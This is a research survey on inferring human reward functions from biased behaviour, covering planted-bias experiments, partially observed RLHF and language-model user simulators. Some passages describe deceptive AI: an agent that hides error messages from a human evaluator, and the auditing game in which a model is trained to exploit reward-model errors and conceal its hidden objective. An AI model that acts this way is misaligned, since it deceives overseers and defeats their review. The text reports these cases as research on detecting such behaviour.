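The proof of Theorem 9 is short enough to work through on the gym example. It adds x to the reward for entering a controllable state and subtracts x divided by the weight of the next step from the reward for each action available there. With x = 20 and a weight of 1/2, the reward for buying rises by 20, and the rewards for exercising or going home after buying each fall by 40.

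| | Original rewards | Alternative rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Buying a membership | −1 | 19 |
| Exercising | −16 | −56 |
| Going home after buying | 0 | −40 |
| Later benefit | 30 | 30 |
| Full plan as the agent values it at the start | 1 | 1 |
| Exercising minus going home, once it has a membership | −1 | −1 |
| Undiscounted total if it buys and exercises | 13 | −7 |
| Undiscounted total if it goes home at the start | 0 | 0 |

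With the changed rewards, naive and sophisticated agents each behave exactly as they did with the original ones. But an assistant that adds up the rewards without discounting should help a person with the original rewards exercise, and should keep a person with the changed rewards from ever joining.

Unlike the sign flip, the alternative uses the same planner as the true explanation, so assuming that people aren't anti-rational can't exclude it. The learner's model is also correct here, whereas the problem in the corridor example depended on a wrong discount factor. The problem now arises when the assistant deliberately plans with different weights.

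This explains why an ambiguity can be harmless for one use and serious for another. Skalse and Abate point out elsewhere that someone who only wants to imitate a demonstrator doesn't need to know its real preferences. Either column of the table would let a machine copy the person in this gym perfectly, but neither reliably shows what the person should do without the bias.

The theorems do allow the learner to consider any reward function at all, and ordinary knowledge would exclude many of them. An observer who knows that going home is always worth 0 can reject the alternative in the table. The naive agent's behaviour would still fit rewards of 2 for buying, 2 for exercising and −6 later, which describe someone who enjoys the gym and suffers for it afterwards. If the observer also knows that buying costs 1, that alternative goes too. The exercise reward e and the later benefit b must then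 satisfy two equations, one from each choice:

e + b/2 = −1 and −1 + e/2 + b/3 = 1

The only solution is e = −16 and b = 30. An exponential discounter's choices would give only one equation, because the two rewards keep the same relative weight at both points. So the bias helps the observer in this case, provided the observer knows the agent's exact choice probabilities and the two fixed rewards.

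### When the person's false beliefs are known

A similar ambiguity arises when the bias concerns what has happened rather than when rewards arrive. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which an AI system learns a reward function from people's choices between pieces of its behaviour. In the paper's model, people see only part of what the system did, form a belief about the rest, and make Boltzmann-rational choices based on the total reward they expect.

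If people see everything, their choice probabilities determine the total reward of every possible course of events, up to a constant. Lang and colleagues prove that if people see only part, another ambiguity can remain, even when the learner knows exactly what people believe after each observation. Extra rewards for the states visited could be added without changing the choices, as long as their total averages to zero under those beliefs, whatever the person sees.

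In their main example, an AI agent installs software and can hide error messages. When the installation succeeds, the log looks the same whether or not the agent had set errors to be hidden. Suppose the person reading this log thinks the two cases are equally likely. That person's choices then reveal only the average value of the two outcomes. If the average is 6, both might be worth 6, or a success might be worth 0 when errors were set to be shown and 12 when they were set to be hidden. A system that inferred the second pair of values would have a reason to hide errors, even though its model of the person's beliefs was correct.

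Lang and colleagues contrast this with ordinary potential shaping, which changes every total by the same constant and so never changes the optimal policy. The evaluator's case is much closer to the discounting problem. The discounter's choices reveal a sum of rewards weighted by delay, while the evaluator's reveal an average weighted by belief. In both cases the learner knows the weights but needs to apply different ones, and many reward functions that are equivalent under the original weights differ once the weights change.

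The ambiguity doesn't always arise. In a second example, a successful installation leaves no message by default, so the person can't tell it from no installation. The agent can also choose a long log, which the person dislikes. Here no unwanted addition satisfies both conditions, and the comparisons determine every total up to a constant.

Lang and colleagues ran a small planted-bias experiment on both examples, using a simulated evaluator whose beliefs they had chosen. They fitted a reward function to the evaluator's exact choice probabilities and computed the best policy for it. Across four settings, a learner that assumed the evaluator saw everything never found the optimal policy, while a learner that modeled the evaluator's beliefs correctly found it in three. In the fourth, the second learner's policy still hid errors, which they attribute to the remaining ambiguity. Their theory also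 predicted ambiguity in one of the three successes, and they attribute that success to luck.

They also prove that when the ambiguity vanishes, a small enough error in the assumed beliefs causes at most a proportional error in the inferred totals. This is more reassuring than the results about discount factors, where no error was small enough to be safe. However, the multiplier can be large if two different reward functions lead to nearly the same choices. Also, nobody knows a real person's beliefs about every possible course of events.

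Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, try to make the required knowledge more realistic. They assume that people judge behaviour by a limited number of features, such as whether a robot hand has grasped a ball. Each course of events has true feature strengths, and the person forms beliefs about those strengths from what they observe. If the hand is only in front of the ball but the person thinks the hand has grasped it, the learner should attribute their approval to grasping.

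The ambiguity vanishes if every combination of features that can occur is a weighted sum of combinations that the person believes in after some observation. Suppose the features are "installed" and "errors hidden", and whenever the person sees a successful log, they believe these features are present at strengths of 1 and 0.5. The learner can then infer only the value of installation plus half the value of hiding errors. If the person also sees some logs that convince them nothing was hidden, the learner can find the value of installation on its own and use subtraction to work out the value of hiding errors.

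Nobody has a list of the features a person uses, but Lang and Forré show that a substitute model can be enough. It must be able to represent every pattern of values and feedback that the true model allows, and the ambiguity must vanish in the substitute too. They suggest building one from the internal representations of large AI models, but they haven't tested this. The two requirements tend to conflict. Adding features makes a substitute more likely to include the ones the person uses, but the person's judgements must then cover more combinations before the ambiguity disappears.

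## Which extra evidence separates values from errors

An observer who can't tell a person's values from their errors can collect other kinds of data by changing the person's circumstances, interfering with the outcomes, asking for comparisons, watching the person learn, or studying how the person reaches decisions. Each of these can remove a particular ambiguity, but only if the observer assumes something about the person's planner.

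### Changing the environment

Potential shaping leaves behaviour unchanged only under one transition rule, so an observer can detect it by changing the rule. In the gym example with a discount factor of 0.9, two people behave identically. The first pays 1 for a membership to get fit. The second enjoys signing up, which gives a reward of 8, and hates wasting a membership. Having a membership is worth 11 to the first person and 1 to the second.

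Suppose another gym keeps every applicant's fee but turns away 95 per cent of them. Applying there is worth

−1 + 0.9 × 0.05 × 11 = −0.5

to the fitness seeker, who stays at home, and

8 + 0.9 × 0.05 × 1 = 8.0

to the person who enjoys signing up, who applies.

Rawat and Rust credit Cao and colleagues (2021) with the general result that an observer who sees an agent in two environments with sufficiently different transition rules can identify the agent's rewards up to a constant. The selective gym alone is not different enough for the observer to distinguish the fitness seeker from someone who gets a reward of 2 from exercising and a later benefit of only 10, because both value exercise at 11 once they have a membership. To tell them apart, the observer would need to see them in a gym where exercise sometimes fails to bring the later benefit.

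A change of environment can also help when the planner has a known bias. Take the hyperbolic discounter with k = 1 who can stop and get 0, or continue and get either −1 now and 1 later, or −2 now and 3 later. Continuing is worth −0.5 in both cases, so the choices look the same. If the later reward arrives only half the time, continuing is worth

−1 + ¼ × 1 = −0.75 or −2 + ¼ × 3 = −1.25.

An observer who knows the noise level can now tell the two cases apart from how often the person continues.

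This works only if the person knows that the reward has become uncertain. Someone who doesn't know this will continue as often as before, and the observer will conclude that the later reward is worth nothing to that person. Economists often assume rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities, but Rawat and Rust call this a strong assumption.

If the observer knows the rewards, it can infer the beliefs instead. Rawat and Rust describe how Anderson and colleagues (2025) did this for professional tennis players. Anderson's team assumed that a server wants only to win the game and limited the form the server's beliefs could take. The team could then infer how each server thought the direction of a serve affected the chance of winning.

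Rawat and Rust also report Yao and colleagues' (2024) result that observing experts with different planning horizons identifies both rewards and discount factors. A case with known discount factors shows why different horizons help. When choosing between stopping and continuing, a person who weights the next step by 0.5 reveals the immediate reward plus half the later one, while a person who weights it by 0.9 reveals the immediate reward plus nine tenths of the later one. These two sums determine both rewards.

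But this works only if the two people want the same things. If the more patient person also enjoys the later reward more, the two equations describe different rewards and the solution fits neither person. The observer has to assume shared values on other grounds.

All these results also require the observer to know the form of the planner, since a degenerate pair of planner and reward can fit behaviour in any number of environments.

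### A biased user in one world, an unbiased user in another

Changing the environment is less useful if the observer doesn't know what the person experiences there. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) study a simulated user that repeatedly chooses among options, each with an unknown chance of success. The user updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule after every outcome. It chooses by Thompson sampling, which means it draws a random success rate for each option from its current beliefs and takes the option with the highest draw.

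The planted bias affects how the user perceives outcomes. The user may mistake a failure for a success, or the reverse, and then updates correctly on what it thinks it saw. The observer sees only the user's choices. Biechy and colleagues withhold the outcomes because a deployed system often can't see them, and they withhold the user's own account because a system that relied on it might reinforce the bias.

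They call a bias static if it doesn't depend on what the user already believes. Such a user perceives a success as a success with probability u, and a failure as a success with probability v. An option with a true success rate of μ therefore seems to succeed at the rate

ν = uμ + v(1 − μ).

In one simulation, u was 0.75 and v was 0.15. The user perceived options with success rates of 20, 50, 60 and 35 per cent as having rates of 27, 45, 51 and 36 per cent.

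Biechy and colleagues prove that this user chooses with exactly the same probabilities as an unbiased user whose options actually succeed at the rates ν. Both users start with the same beliefs, so they are equally likely to choose each option. Whichever option they choose, they are equally likely to perceive a success. After perceiving the same outcome, they again hold the same beliefs, so the same argument applies to every later round.

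So an observer who starts out thinking these two explanations are equally likely will still think so after any number of choices. Biechy and colleagues trained two kinds of classifier on 10,000 simulated users of each type and also calculated the best possible decision rule. For sequences of up to 800 choices, all of them identified the biased users with accuracy within 0.003 of 0.500. This result is more a check on the proof than separate evidence, because both sets of choices come from the same distribution.

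The ambiguity is often harmless to an assistant that only has to find the best option. Whenever u is greater than v, the biased user still ranks the options correctly but sees smaller differences between them. The ranking reverses if v is greater. With u = 0.3 and v = 0.8, a setting also tested, an option that succeeds 20 per cent of the time seems to succeed 70 per cent of the time, while one that succeeds 60 per cent of the time seems to succeed 50 per cent. An assistant that relied on this user's choices would recommend the worse option.

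The proof also works only if the observer doesn't know the true success rates. In the same simulations, an observer who could see the real outcomes learned which users were biased.

### Forcing failures

Biechy and colleagues model a user whose confirmation bias grows with its confidence. The user always notices successes, but the more it trusts an option, the more likely it is to mistake that option's failures for successes. They prove that, unless the user's prior makes near-perfect alternatives too likely, there is some chance that it will choose a worse option in every round forever. In one simulation with four options, biased users had lost 17 times as much reward as unbiased ones after 1,000 rounds. In 1,824 of 4,000 runs, the user became locked into an option that succeeded only half the time, although another succeeded 80 per cent of the time.

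The observer can use this stubbornness to detect the bias by making an option fail whenever the user picks it. Suppose the user expects the option to succeed 83 per cent of the time, with about the confidence that six past outcomes would justify. After 16 forced failures, an unbiased user expects it to succeed 23 per cent of the time and will probably prefer something else. A biased user who mistook all 16 for successes expects 95 per cent and keeps choosing it.

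Biechy and colleagues tested two versions. In the coercive version, the observer also makes the user choose the option in every round until the final one, when the user chooses freely. In the other version, the user always chooses freely, and the observer intervenes only when the user picks that option. The table shows how long each version took. In the last column, I is the number of failures that an unbiased user had when choosing freely.

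| Failures misread at the start | Accuracy reached | Rounds, coercive | Rounds, free choice | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.97% | 75% | 5.2 | 6.4 | 4.8 |
| 99.97% | 90% | 11.2 | 16.6 | 8.1 |
| 99.97% | 95% | 16.1 | 27.0 | 9.6 |
| 92% | 95% | 18.0 | 33.9 | 10.2 |
| 89% | 95% | 23.7 | not within 600 | – |

The observer needed about 16 rounds with forced choices and 27 with free ones. Biechy and colleagues also prove that 260 rounds are always enough with forced choices at these settings, but they prove no such limit for free choices. Free choice takes longer, but unbiased users have about 40 per cent fewer failures because they soon leave the failing option.

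However, the biased user in the main experiment is extreme: at the start it notices only about one failure in 3,600. A user that misreads 89 per cent of failures is still heavily biased, yet the free-choice test did not identify it reliably within 600 rounds. This user notices enough failures to lose confidence, and as its confidence falls it notices more of them, so it starts to behave like an unbiased user.

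Biechy and colleagues also measured the bias in a small language model, Qwen3-4B, playing a user. When its history made the model about 83 per cent confident, it reported success after 35 per cent of failures, the highest rate they found. It always reported real successes correctly. This bias follows the pattern their theory describes, but it is far weaker than the bias in the main experiment, and the parameters they fitted to it fall well outside the range where the 260-round guarantee holds.

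The same model did poorly as an observer. Given the choices and a log of the forced failures, it classified 68 per cent of users correctly in the coercive test and 55 per cent in the free-choice test after 256 rounds. Its confidence scores were more informative, and at best ranked a biased user above an unbiased one 92 per cent of the time.

Forced failures reveal nothing about a static bias if v is zero, because the biased user then never mistakes a failure for a success. Biased and unbiased users both recognize every forced failure, so their beliefs and choices do not diverge. If v is above zero, the biased user mistakes some forced failures for successes and the two users can diverge, but Biechy and colleagues do not show how quickly. They also leave open which interventions would identify such a bias and whether an observer could detect confirmation bias without intervening.

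The test also assumes that the user values success, so it treats persistence after failure as a sign of bias. Someone who keeps buying tickets to watch a losing team would look biased in this test, though they may be loyal. Biechy and colleagues acknowledge that habits, attitudes to risk and changing goals could also explain real choices.

Biechy and colleagues don't propose using the test on people as it stands. Even 16 failures in a row would frustrate users and could lose their trust, and detecting a bias does not correct it or make anyone better off. They also say that systems should never fabricate outcomes, which rules out using the intervention from their simulations on people. They recommend consented, low-stakes studies with counter-evidence that the person can verify. Researchers would also need to know the truth independently, because a confident person may be right, and they would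 need control groups to distinguish a change of belief from tiredness or annoyance.

### Comparing short clips

An observer can also show people two short clips of behaviour and ask which they prefer. People then judge outcomes they can see, whereas a demonstrator's actions show only what the demonstrator expected to happen.

A preference between clips can still depend on a false belief. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, give the example of a robot that should reach a treasure quickly. One clip shows the robot taking one step to the left edge of a grid, and the other shows it taking two steps that bring it closer to the treasure. A person who wrongly believes that the robot can leave on the left and reappear on the right may prefer the first clip. A learner that knows the edges are solid, and assumes the person knows this too, may conclude that the person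 wants the robot at the left edge.

Marklund and Van Roy instead give each clip the score

r₁ + r₂ + … + V(last state),

where the r terms are the rewards during the clip and V is the person's own estimate, right or wrong, of what will follow. The learner infers both the rewards and V from the choices. In the example, it can attribute the person's preference to a high V at the left edge and leave the reward there unchanged.

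The rewards and V can be separated because a clip's score counts rewards at every step but V only once, at the last state. If two clips end in the same state, V cancels out and the comparison depends only on the rewards. Comparing clips that start in different states also reveals potential shaping, which adds to a clip's total reward the potential of its last state minus that of its first. A change in V can cancel the last state's potential, but nothing in the score can cancel the first state's.

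Marklund and Van Roy prove that any rewards and V that fit all of a person's preferences between clips also give the person's preferences over complete futures. They assume that some reward function represents those preferences over complete futures, and that the person judges every clip by imagining its continuation in the same way. The imagined future can be wrong, but its long-run course must not depend on where the clip ended.

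The method was tested on two simulated people who both wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a 5-by-5 grid and stay there. One wrongly believed the robot could pass through a wall and come out on the opposite side. Both made noisy choices between clips that covered three squares and ended in different places. The learner recovered the same reward function from both, with a typical error of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 after about 15,000 comparisons. Larger values of V slowed learning, and using clips that ended in the same square sped it up.

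This planted-bias experiment succeeded, but its simulated people chose by exactly the formula the learner assumed. Marklund and Van Roy also consider people who judge each move by how it compares with the best move available. If such a person has false beliefs, the error affects the score of every move and ends up in the learned reward. So the method separates goals from false beliefs only if those beliefs affect the choice through V. It also assumes that people choose the clip they prefer more often than not, which rules out the sign flip.

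### Demonstrators who are still learning

A person's early mistakes may disappear with practice, so an observer could give more weight to what the person eventually does. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* gives the example of someone who tries many kinds of film before finding they like thrillers best. The paper works out what an observer can infer under two assumptions about how such a person learns.

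One assumption is that the learner's average regret per step shrinks to zero. The observer can then identify a best action but not how much better it is than the others, if at all. For example, a learner who always takes the same action might value it above the others or might value them all equally. A good strategy for the observer is to assign a reward of 1 to the learner's last action and 0 to every other action. Acting on these rewards loses at most one more unit of reward in total than the learner's mistakes did. But this strategy is little more than Armstrong and Mindermann's greedy pair, and it would be a poor guide in any other environment.

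The other assumption is that the learner becomes Boltzmann-rational as its estimates approach the true rewards. It never stops making mistakes, but it makes worse ones less often, so the observer can count how often the learner has taken each action and convert the frequencies into rewards.

Suppose one of two films is better by one unit and β = 1. The person picks each film half the time for the first 100 choices, then picks the better film 73 per cent of the time. The observer estimates the difference at 0.89 after 1,000 choices and 0.99 after 10,000, because the first 100 choices make up a smaller share of the total.

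This method recovers the rewards up to a constant when there is a single state. With many states, it recovers only the values of the actions, which include their later consequences, so the observer still has to infer the rewards from these values. The observer must also know β, and the guarantee weakens when the learner rarely takes some action.

Both assumptions require the person to eventually learn the truth, but Biechy and colleagues' trapped user does not. It keeps losing reward at a steady rate while growing more certain that it has chosen well, so an observer who waited for its mistakes to fade would conclude that it prefers the worse option.

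### Looking at how a choice comes about

Two agents that behave identically may reach their decisions in different ways. Armstrong and Mindermann use this idea in an appendix to sketch one possible normative assumption. They return to the example of Alice, who calls Bob's bet at poker because she wants either his money or his affection. They write a short program for each motive.

The program for money estimates Alice's chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The program for love estimates her chance from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. Both programs call when Alice has a strong hand and Bob seems confident, but anyone who reads the code can tell whether Alice wants to win or lose.

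That conclusion assumes that the parts of an algorithm mean what their names suggest. The program for love calculates a number from Bob's behaviour, labels it her chance of winning, and calls if the number is low. If we relabel the number as her chance of losing, the same program describes an Alice who wants the money and thinks confident players are bluffing.

The unlabelled parts of a brain pose the same difficulty. Armstrong and Mindermann identify it as the symbol grounding problem, which is how a symbol inside an agent comes to refer to something outside it. Knowledge of the brain could still rule out many planners, such as an indifferent one that stores a complete list of actions.

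### Asking people what they want

People's answers to questions about their values are also behaviour, so an observer who asks still needs a model of how people's values lead to their answers.

Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that a gym member values fitness or doesn't. The member says "I wish I went more often". If 90 per cent of people who value fitness would say this and 10 per cent of the others would, the observer should be 90 per cent sure that the member values fitness. If instead 60 per cent of the others would say it to sound responsible, the observer should be only 60 per cent sure. Asking the member again would probably produce the same answer for the same reason. To find out how often people say it insincerely, the observer would have to know what some of them value.

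Honest answers can also be wrong, because people have blind spots about their own biases, and even accurate answers can conflict. Before joining a gym, a naive discounter will say that buying a membership and exercising is worthwhile. After buying the membership, the same person will say that exercising isn't worth the effort. An assistant that follows either answer treats the other as a mistake.

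## What success on synthetic agents shows about people

An experimenter can check any of these methods on a simulated agent but not on a person, because nobody can look up a person's true reward function. We therefore need to know what a success on simulated agents establishes before we can infer anything about people from it.

### Two programs that behave alike

Suppose one experimenter programs the naive discounter from the gym example and another programs its sign flip. Both agents buy a membership and go home, so a learner infers the same rewards from either agent's behavior. If it infers the discounter's rewards, it is exactly right about the first agent, but an assistant that relied on this answer to help the second would bring about that agent's worst outcome.

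The general argument has four steps:

1. The planted reward function is a fact about the program. The experimenter knows it from writing the program, not from watching the agent.
2. By Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, programs with other reward functions can produce the same behaviour.
3. A learner that sees only behaviour gives the same answer for all of these programs, so it is wrong about most of them.
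4. Whether it is right in a particular experiment therefore depends on which program the experimenter chose to write.

A correct recovery shows that the learner's assumptions match the experimenter's. This is unsurprising when the same researchers choose both, as when Chan and colleagues gave their learner the demonstrator's planner. To apply the method to a person, a researcher needs the further premise that the learner's assumptions fit that person's planner. Recovering rewards from programs alone cannot confirm this premise, however many are recovered.

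### What the experiments can refute

The experiments are still useful because they can show that a method doesn't work. A learner that fails even when the experimenter has made its assumptions true is unlikely to succeed with people, for whom nobody can make them true. The experiments can also provide counterexamples to general claims. In the experiment by Shah and colleagues, the best predictor of moves inferred useless rewards, which shows that predicting behavior well doesn't guarantee inferring useful rewards, whether or not gridworld agents resemble people.

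Success on synthetic agents is also stronger evidence about people when one method works with many planted planners. A method that recovers rewards from a single kind of agent may work only because it happens to suit that agent, but Shah and colleagues tested their learners on twelve demonstrators without labeling which was which. The more varied the planners a method can handle, the less it matters whether the experimenter guessed people's biases correctly.

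How much success on synthetic agents shows about people depends on how the experimenter chose the planners. All twelve planners were versions of value iteration, and none was designed to do badly. Shah and colleagues also explain that some real biases did not fit their grids. People judge events to be more likely if they are recent or easy to recall, but these effects depend so heavily on context that the researchers saw no obvious way to reproduce them, so they planted simple overconfidence and underconfidence instead. They stress that people may err in ways completely different from any of their examples. The twelve successes are therefore evidence about similar planners, but they don't show how closely people resemble those planners.

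### Looking inside the agent

The programs in the two rooms behave alike, but only one of them reverses the rewards before planning, and an observer who could read the code would see this. Engineers distinguish black-box knowledge of what a system does in every situation from white-box knowledge, which also covers how its parts produce that behaviour. The theorem concerns an observer with complete black-box knowledge, so it does not cover the additional evidence that white-box access provides.

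However, the observer cannot determine from the code alone which parts represent preferences. Without any restriction on the labels, the observer could call almost the whole program an "action selector" and leave "preferences" as a channel that has no effect, which again gives the indifferent planner.

A further assumption about structure can exclude this labelling. For example, people's preferences usually change more slowly than their beliefs, so a single observation should change the part labelled "preferences" less than the part labelled "beliefs". An observer could measure how quickly each part changes. Calling the slowly changing part the person's preferences is a normative assumption, though a more modest one than a complete list of biases.

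The brain may have no separate part that holds a person's preferences. Preferences could be a summary that observers compute from many parts of the brain, much as a country's average income is computed from many households. In planted-bias experiments, the experimenter puts the program's reward function in a separate block of code. Finding that block doesn't show that a method could find a person's preferences if they were spread across the whole brain.

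### Mixed biases that change with the task

Chan and colleagues say they simulated people partly because real people have a mixture of biases, some of them undiscovered, but each of their simulated demonstrators had only one bias. The eight types of bias they used could form 247 combinations of two or more, before allowing for different strengths.

The same person may also show a bias in one task and not in another. In *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, Pilli and Nallur (2026) tested this with 1,648 people who talked to a chatbot before making a choice. Some answered easy questions, such as whether they liked pop music. Others had to compare several musicians, each described in terms of earlier ones, and remember the details of the last one.

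Three of the choice problems tested framing, in which how the options are presented affects the choice. The other three tested status quo bias, a preference for whichever option is described as the current one. The table gives the size of each effect as Cohen's h, which measures the difference between two proportions. For example, the difference between 50 and 60 per cent gives a value of 0.2, and the difference between 50 and 83 per cent gives 0.73.

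| Choice problem | Bias tested | After an easy chat | After a demanding chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe or risky plan | Framing | 0.21 | 0.73 |
| Restaurant distance in miles or minutes | Framing | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| Public transport or car | Framing | 0.23 | 0.57 |
| Dividing a budget | Status quo | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Investing money | Status quo | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Choosing a college job | Status quo | 0.46 | 0.58 |

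People showed a strong status quo bias when dividing a budget and almost none when investing money. A demanding conversation greatly increased the framing effect in the choice between plans, but left status quo bias about the same. A planner with one fixed setting for each bias cannot reproduce this pattern. Shah and colleagues' learner requires people to plan the same way only across sufficiently similar tasks, but it is hard to know in advance which tasks those are, since dividing a budget and investing money seem similar enough.

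The experiment also measures bias only in groups. Pilli and Nallur assigned people to versions at random, so the groups had similar values on average, and a large difference in their choices probably came from the presentation. But each person saw only one version, so the results don't show which individuals would have chosen differently if shown another.

Calling the difference a bias also requires a judgement about what should affect a choice. In the transport problem, some people received a reminder about environmental sustainability. A person who then chose the bus may have given in to a nudge or remembered something they cared about.

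Both groups acknowledge that they have not tested their methods on people. Chan and colleagues obtained most of their results in random MDPs and gridworlds. They describe their paper as an analysis rather than a practical algorithm, and call for methods that can handle a variety of biases in larger settings. Shah and colleagues used simple simulated problems because these gave them a known answer and far more data than they could easily collect from people. They suggest using many tasks to learn which planners are likely, and also inferring the demonstrator's beliefs.

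Another approach is to change how people answer to suit the learner. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2026) tests whether people can be influenced to express preferences in the way a learning method assumes. If they can be, the learner's model of their answers becomes more accurate. The researcher still has to assume that the new answers reflect what people value and that the influence did not change their values.

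### Demonstrators made from language models

Instead of writing a planner, an experimenter can ask a language model to play a person. This makes it easy to simulate conversations and everyday choices that do not fit in a gridworld. But the planted reward function is now a description in a prompt, and the experimenter has to check whether the model acts on it.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences*, found that changing one planted trait could alter another. They tested two simulators of people browsing recommended films or CDs. Each prompt described the user's tastes and how active the user was. The activity level was supposed to affect only how long the user kept browsing. In this report's terms, it was part of the planner, and the tastes were part of the reward function. The simulated user saw 20 items, four to a page, with the best matches first.

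The researchers raised users' activity from low to high without changing their tastes. With one simulator and the film data, average pages viewed rose from 1.0 to 3.1, and the average satisfaction score rose from 3.18 to 7.44. The active users also chose films that were less similar to their described tastes. When nine out of ten films were poor matches, satisfaction still rose from 3.06 to 6.51.

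Real people did not become less selective in this way. In the film data, more active users gave lower ratings on average (correlation −0.37). The correlation in the CD data was also negative but very weak (−0.07).

In a hand-written program that discounts future rewards, an experimenter can increase the discount rate k without changing the rewards, because the program stores them separately. A language model processes the whole prompt together, so an instruction to keep browsing can also affect what the simulated user accepts. If a learner inferred broad tastes from this behaviour, the experimenter would mark that inference wrong for disagreeing with the prompt, even though it might describe the simulated user accurately.

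Kim and colleagues reduced the problem by using each real user's history to work out how well a page should match that user's favourite categories. They then told the model whether each page met that standard and made it leave after two poor pages in a row. Simulated active users then browsed fewer poor matches, but this was partly because the researchers had written more of the planner themselves.

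Telling a model to be biased can also produce biases that people don't show. Pilli and Nallur gave GPT-4.1 each participant's demographic details and conversation, then asked it to make the participant's choice. They compared the model with people on the six problems after each kind of chat, for a total of twelve comparisons. When they only briefly instructed the model to act as a research participant, it matched people in nine comparisons on whether there was a significant bias. When they told it to be highly susceptible to biases, it matched them in only seven, because it showed a bias in five of the six cases where people did not.

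The sizes of the models' effects were further from human behaviour than these scores suggest. In the investment problem, the model told to be biased had an effect size of about 2.8, roughly the difference between 1 and 99 per cent, while people's was below 0.1. The briefly instructed model showed status quo bias in the job problem, as people did, but its effect size was also about 2.8, compared with 0.5 for people.

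The model also didn't seem to learn much from what individual participants had said. When Pilli and Nallur replaced the participants' replies with random text, its predictive accuracy hardly changed. An experimenter therefore can't assume that adding a person's conversation will make the model simulate that person.

Using several models may not solve these problems, because the models can make the same mistakes, and comparing the models with each other cannot reveal the mistakes they share. Zerhoudi (2026), in *Wrong Together*, asked six models to answer 60 survey questions as people from 12 countries, then compared their answers with real surveys. Errors common to all six models accounted for 58 per cent of the variation in error.

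About two thirds of this shared error was the same in every country, so it cancelled out when Zerhoudi compared countries. Disagreement between the models was therefore a better warning of error in those comparisons. A wrong estimate showed more disagreement than a right one 87 per cent of the time for differences between countries, but only 71 per cent of the time for a single country's answers. Zerhoudi also used real answers from seven countries to reduce the average error in the other five from 19.4 to 12.9 percentage points.

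These were survey answers rather than sequences of actions, and nobody tried to infer reward functions from them. But they weaken the argument from robustness when the demonstrators are language models. If six models share most of their errors, a learner that succeeds with all of them has passed fewer than six independent tests, and measuring the size of those errors requires human data.

### A hidden objective and four teams of investigators

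In most planted-bias experiments, the researchers who choose the demonstrator also choose the method for interpreting it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave these tasks to different people. One team at Anthropic trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, and four other teams tried to find it without knowing how the model was trained.

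The intended objective was to do whatever reward models score highly, even when the language model had information that the score was a mistake. Reward models imitate human judgements and score a language model's answers during training. The researchers trained the language model on invented documents describing 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate even when chocolate does not belong. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these errors and to conceal this.

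Marks and colleagues could not write this objective into the program. They could train the model to behave in particular ways, but had to infer its objective from what it did in new situations. The model also exploited the five errors they had left out of the second stage of training, as well as new ones described in its prompt, which is good evidence that it had learned more than 47 separate habits. Their label for the planted objective therefore depends partly on the model's behaviour, whereas a gridworld experimenter can read the reward function in the code.

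The four teams had different kinds of access. Some used sparse autoencoders, which split a network's internal activity into parts that people can interpret. The table gives the time each successful team took to discover the model's knowledge of the invented errors.

| Team | Access | Total hours worked | Found the objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model's internals and training data | 1.5 | Yes |
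| 2 | Model's internals and training data | 31 | Yes |
| 3 | Same, but without sparse autoencoders | 10 | Yes |
| 4 | Conversations with the model only | More than 70 | No |

The training data made the biggest difference. All three successful teams found the invented documents, which made up only one in 10,000 of the texts in the main collection. In practice, Team 3 never examined the model's internals. It got the model to mention suspicious topics, then searched the data. Marks and colleagues later found that a simple search by meaning, using the same phrase that had led Team 1 to the documents, could also locate them. The game is therefore stronger evidence for the value of knowing how an agent was made than for that of looking inside it.

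Team 4 could not rule out that someone had trained each odd behaviour directly. Marks and colleagues make the same point about audits in general, that a model could show all 52 behaviours for some other reason. They also warn against relying too heavily on the comparison between teams, because there were only four teams, they differed in size and background, and the documents stated the crucial information unusually clearly.

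A replication provides some evidence that examining a model's internal features can help reveal its objective when questioning fails. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, trained another language model, Llama 3.3 70B, in a similar way. After further training to resist questioning, it almost never revealed its objective, even with techniques that had sometimes worked on the original model. But one internal feature was active both when the model exploited several different errors, including adding unnecessary decimal places and recommending films, and when it processed the invented documents. The feature also responded to chemistry and other technical subjects, and Sheshadri and colleagues did not test whether investigators would have recognised what it represented.

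The results from *AuditBench* (2026), a collection of 56 models with 14 kinds of planted behaviour, suggest the opposite. An AI investigator examined the models with different tools and did best with those that used another model to generate varied prompts, not those for examining internal activity. However, its task was to identify the planted behaviour, and questioning is better suited to finding out what a model does than why it does it.

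Researchers who study people have less information than the successful teams had. They can observe some brain activity and ask about a person's past, but they have no complete record of the experiences that shaped that person.

### Values that would change on reflection

Some proposals would have an AI system pursue what people would want if they were better informed and had thought longer, rather than what they want now. The best known is Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, in which "coherent" refers to the wishes that different people would share after this reflection. Planted-bias experiments are relevant to only part of this task. This conclusion extends the argument about planted labels, and the experimenters do not draw it.

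A planted reward function can test whether a method extracts an agent's present values. To test whether the method can predict the agent's values after reflection, the experimenter must also plant a rule for how they change:

R′ = u(R, e)

Here R is the current reward function, e is a new experience or argument, and u is the rule that returns the revised reward function R′. The experimenter could apply u and compare the resulting values with the method's prediction.

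Suppose two naive discounters have the same rewards in the gym example, and neither has ever exercised regularly. After a month of exercise, the first agent's penalty for effort would fall from 16 to 6, while the second agent's reward from the later benefit would fall from 30 to 10. For now, both buy a membership and go home, so neither gets the experience that would change its values. A learner could recover both agents' planners and present rewards perfectly without being able to predict that, after the change, buying and exercising would be worth 23 to the first and −7 to the second.

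An assistant could find out how each agent's values change by getting the agents to exercise for a month. But this test would change their values, and the second agent might wish the assistant hadn't run it.

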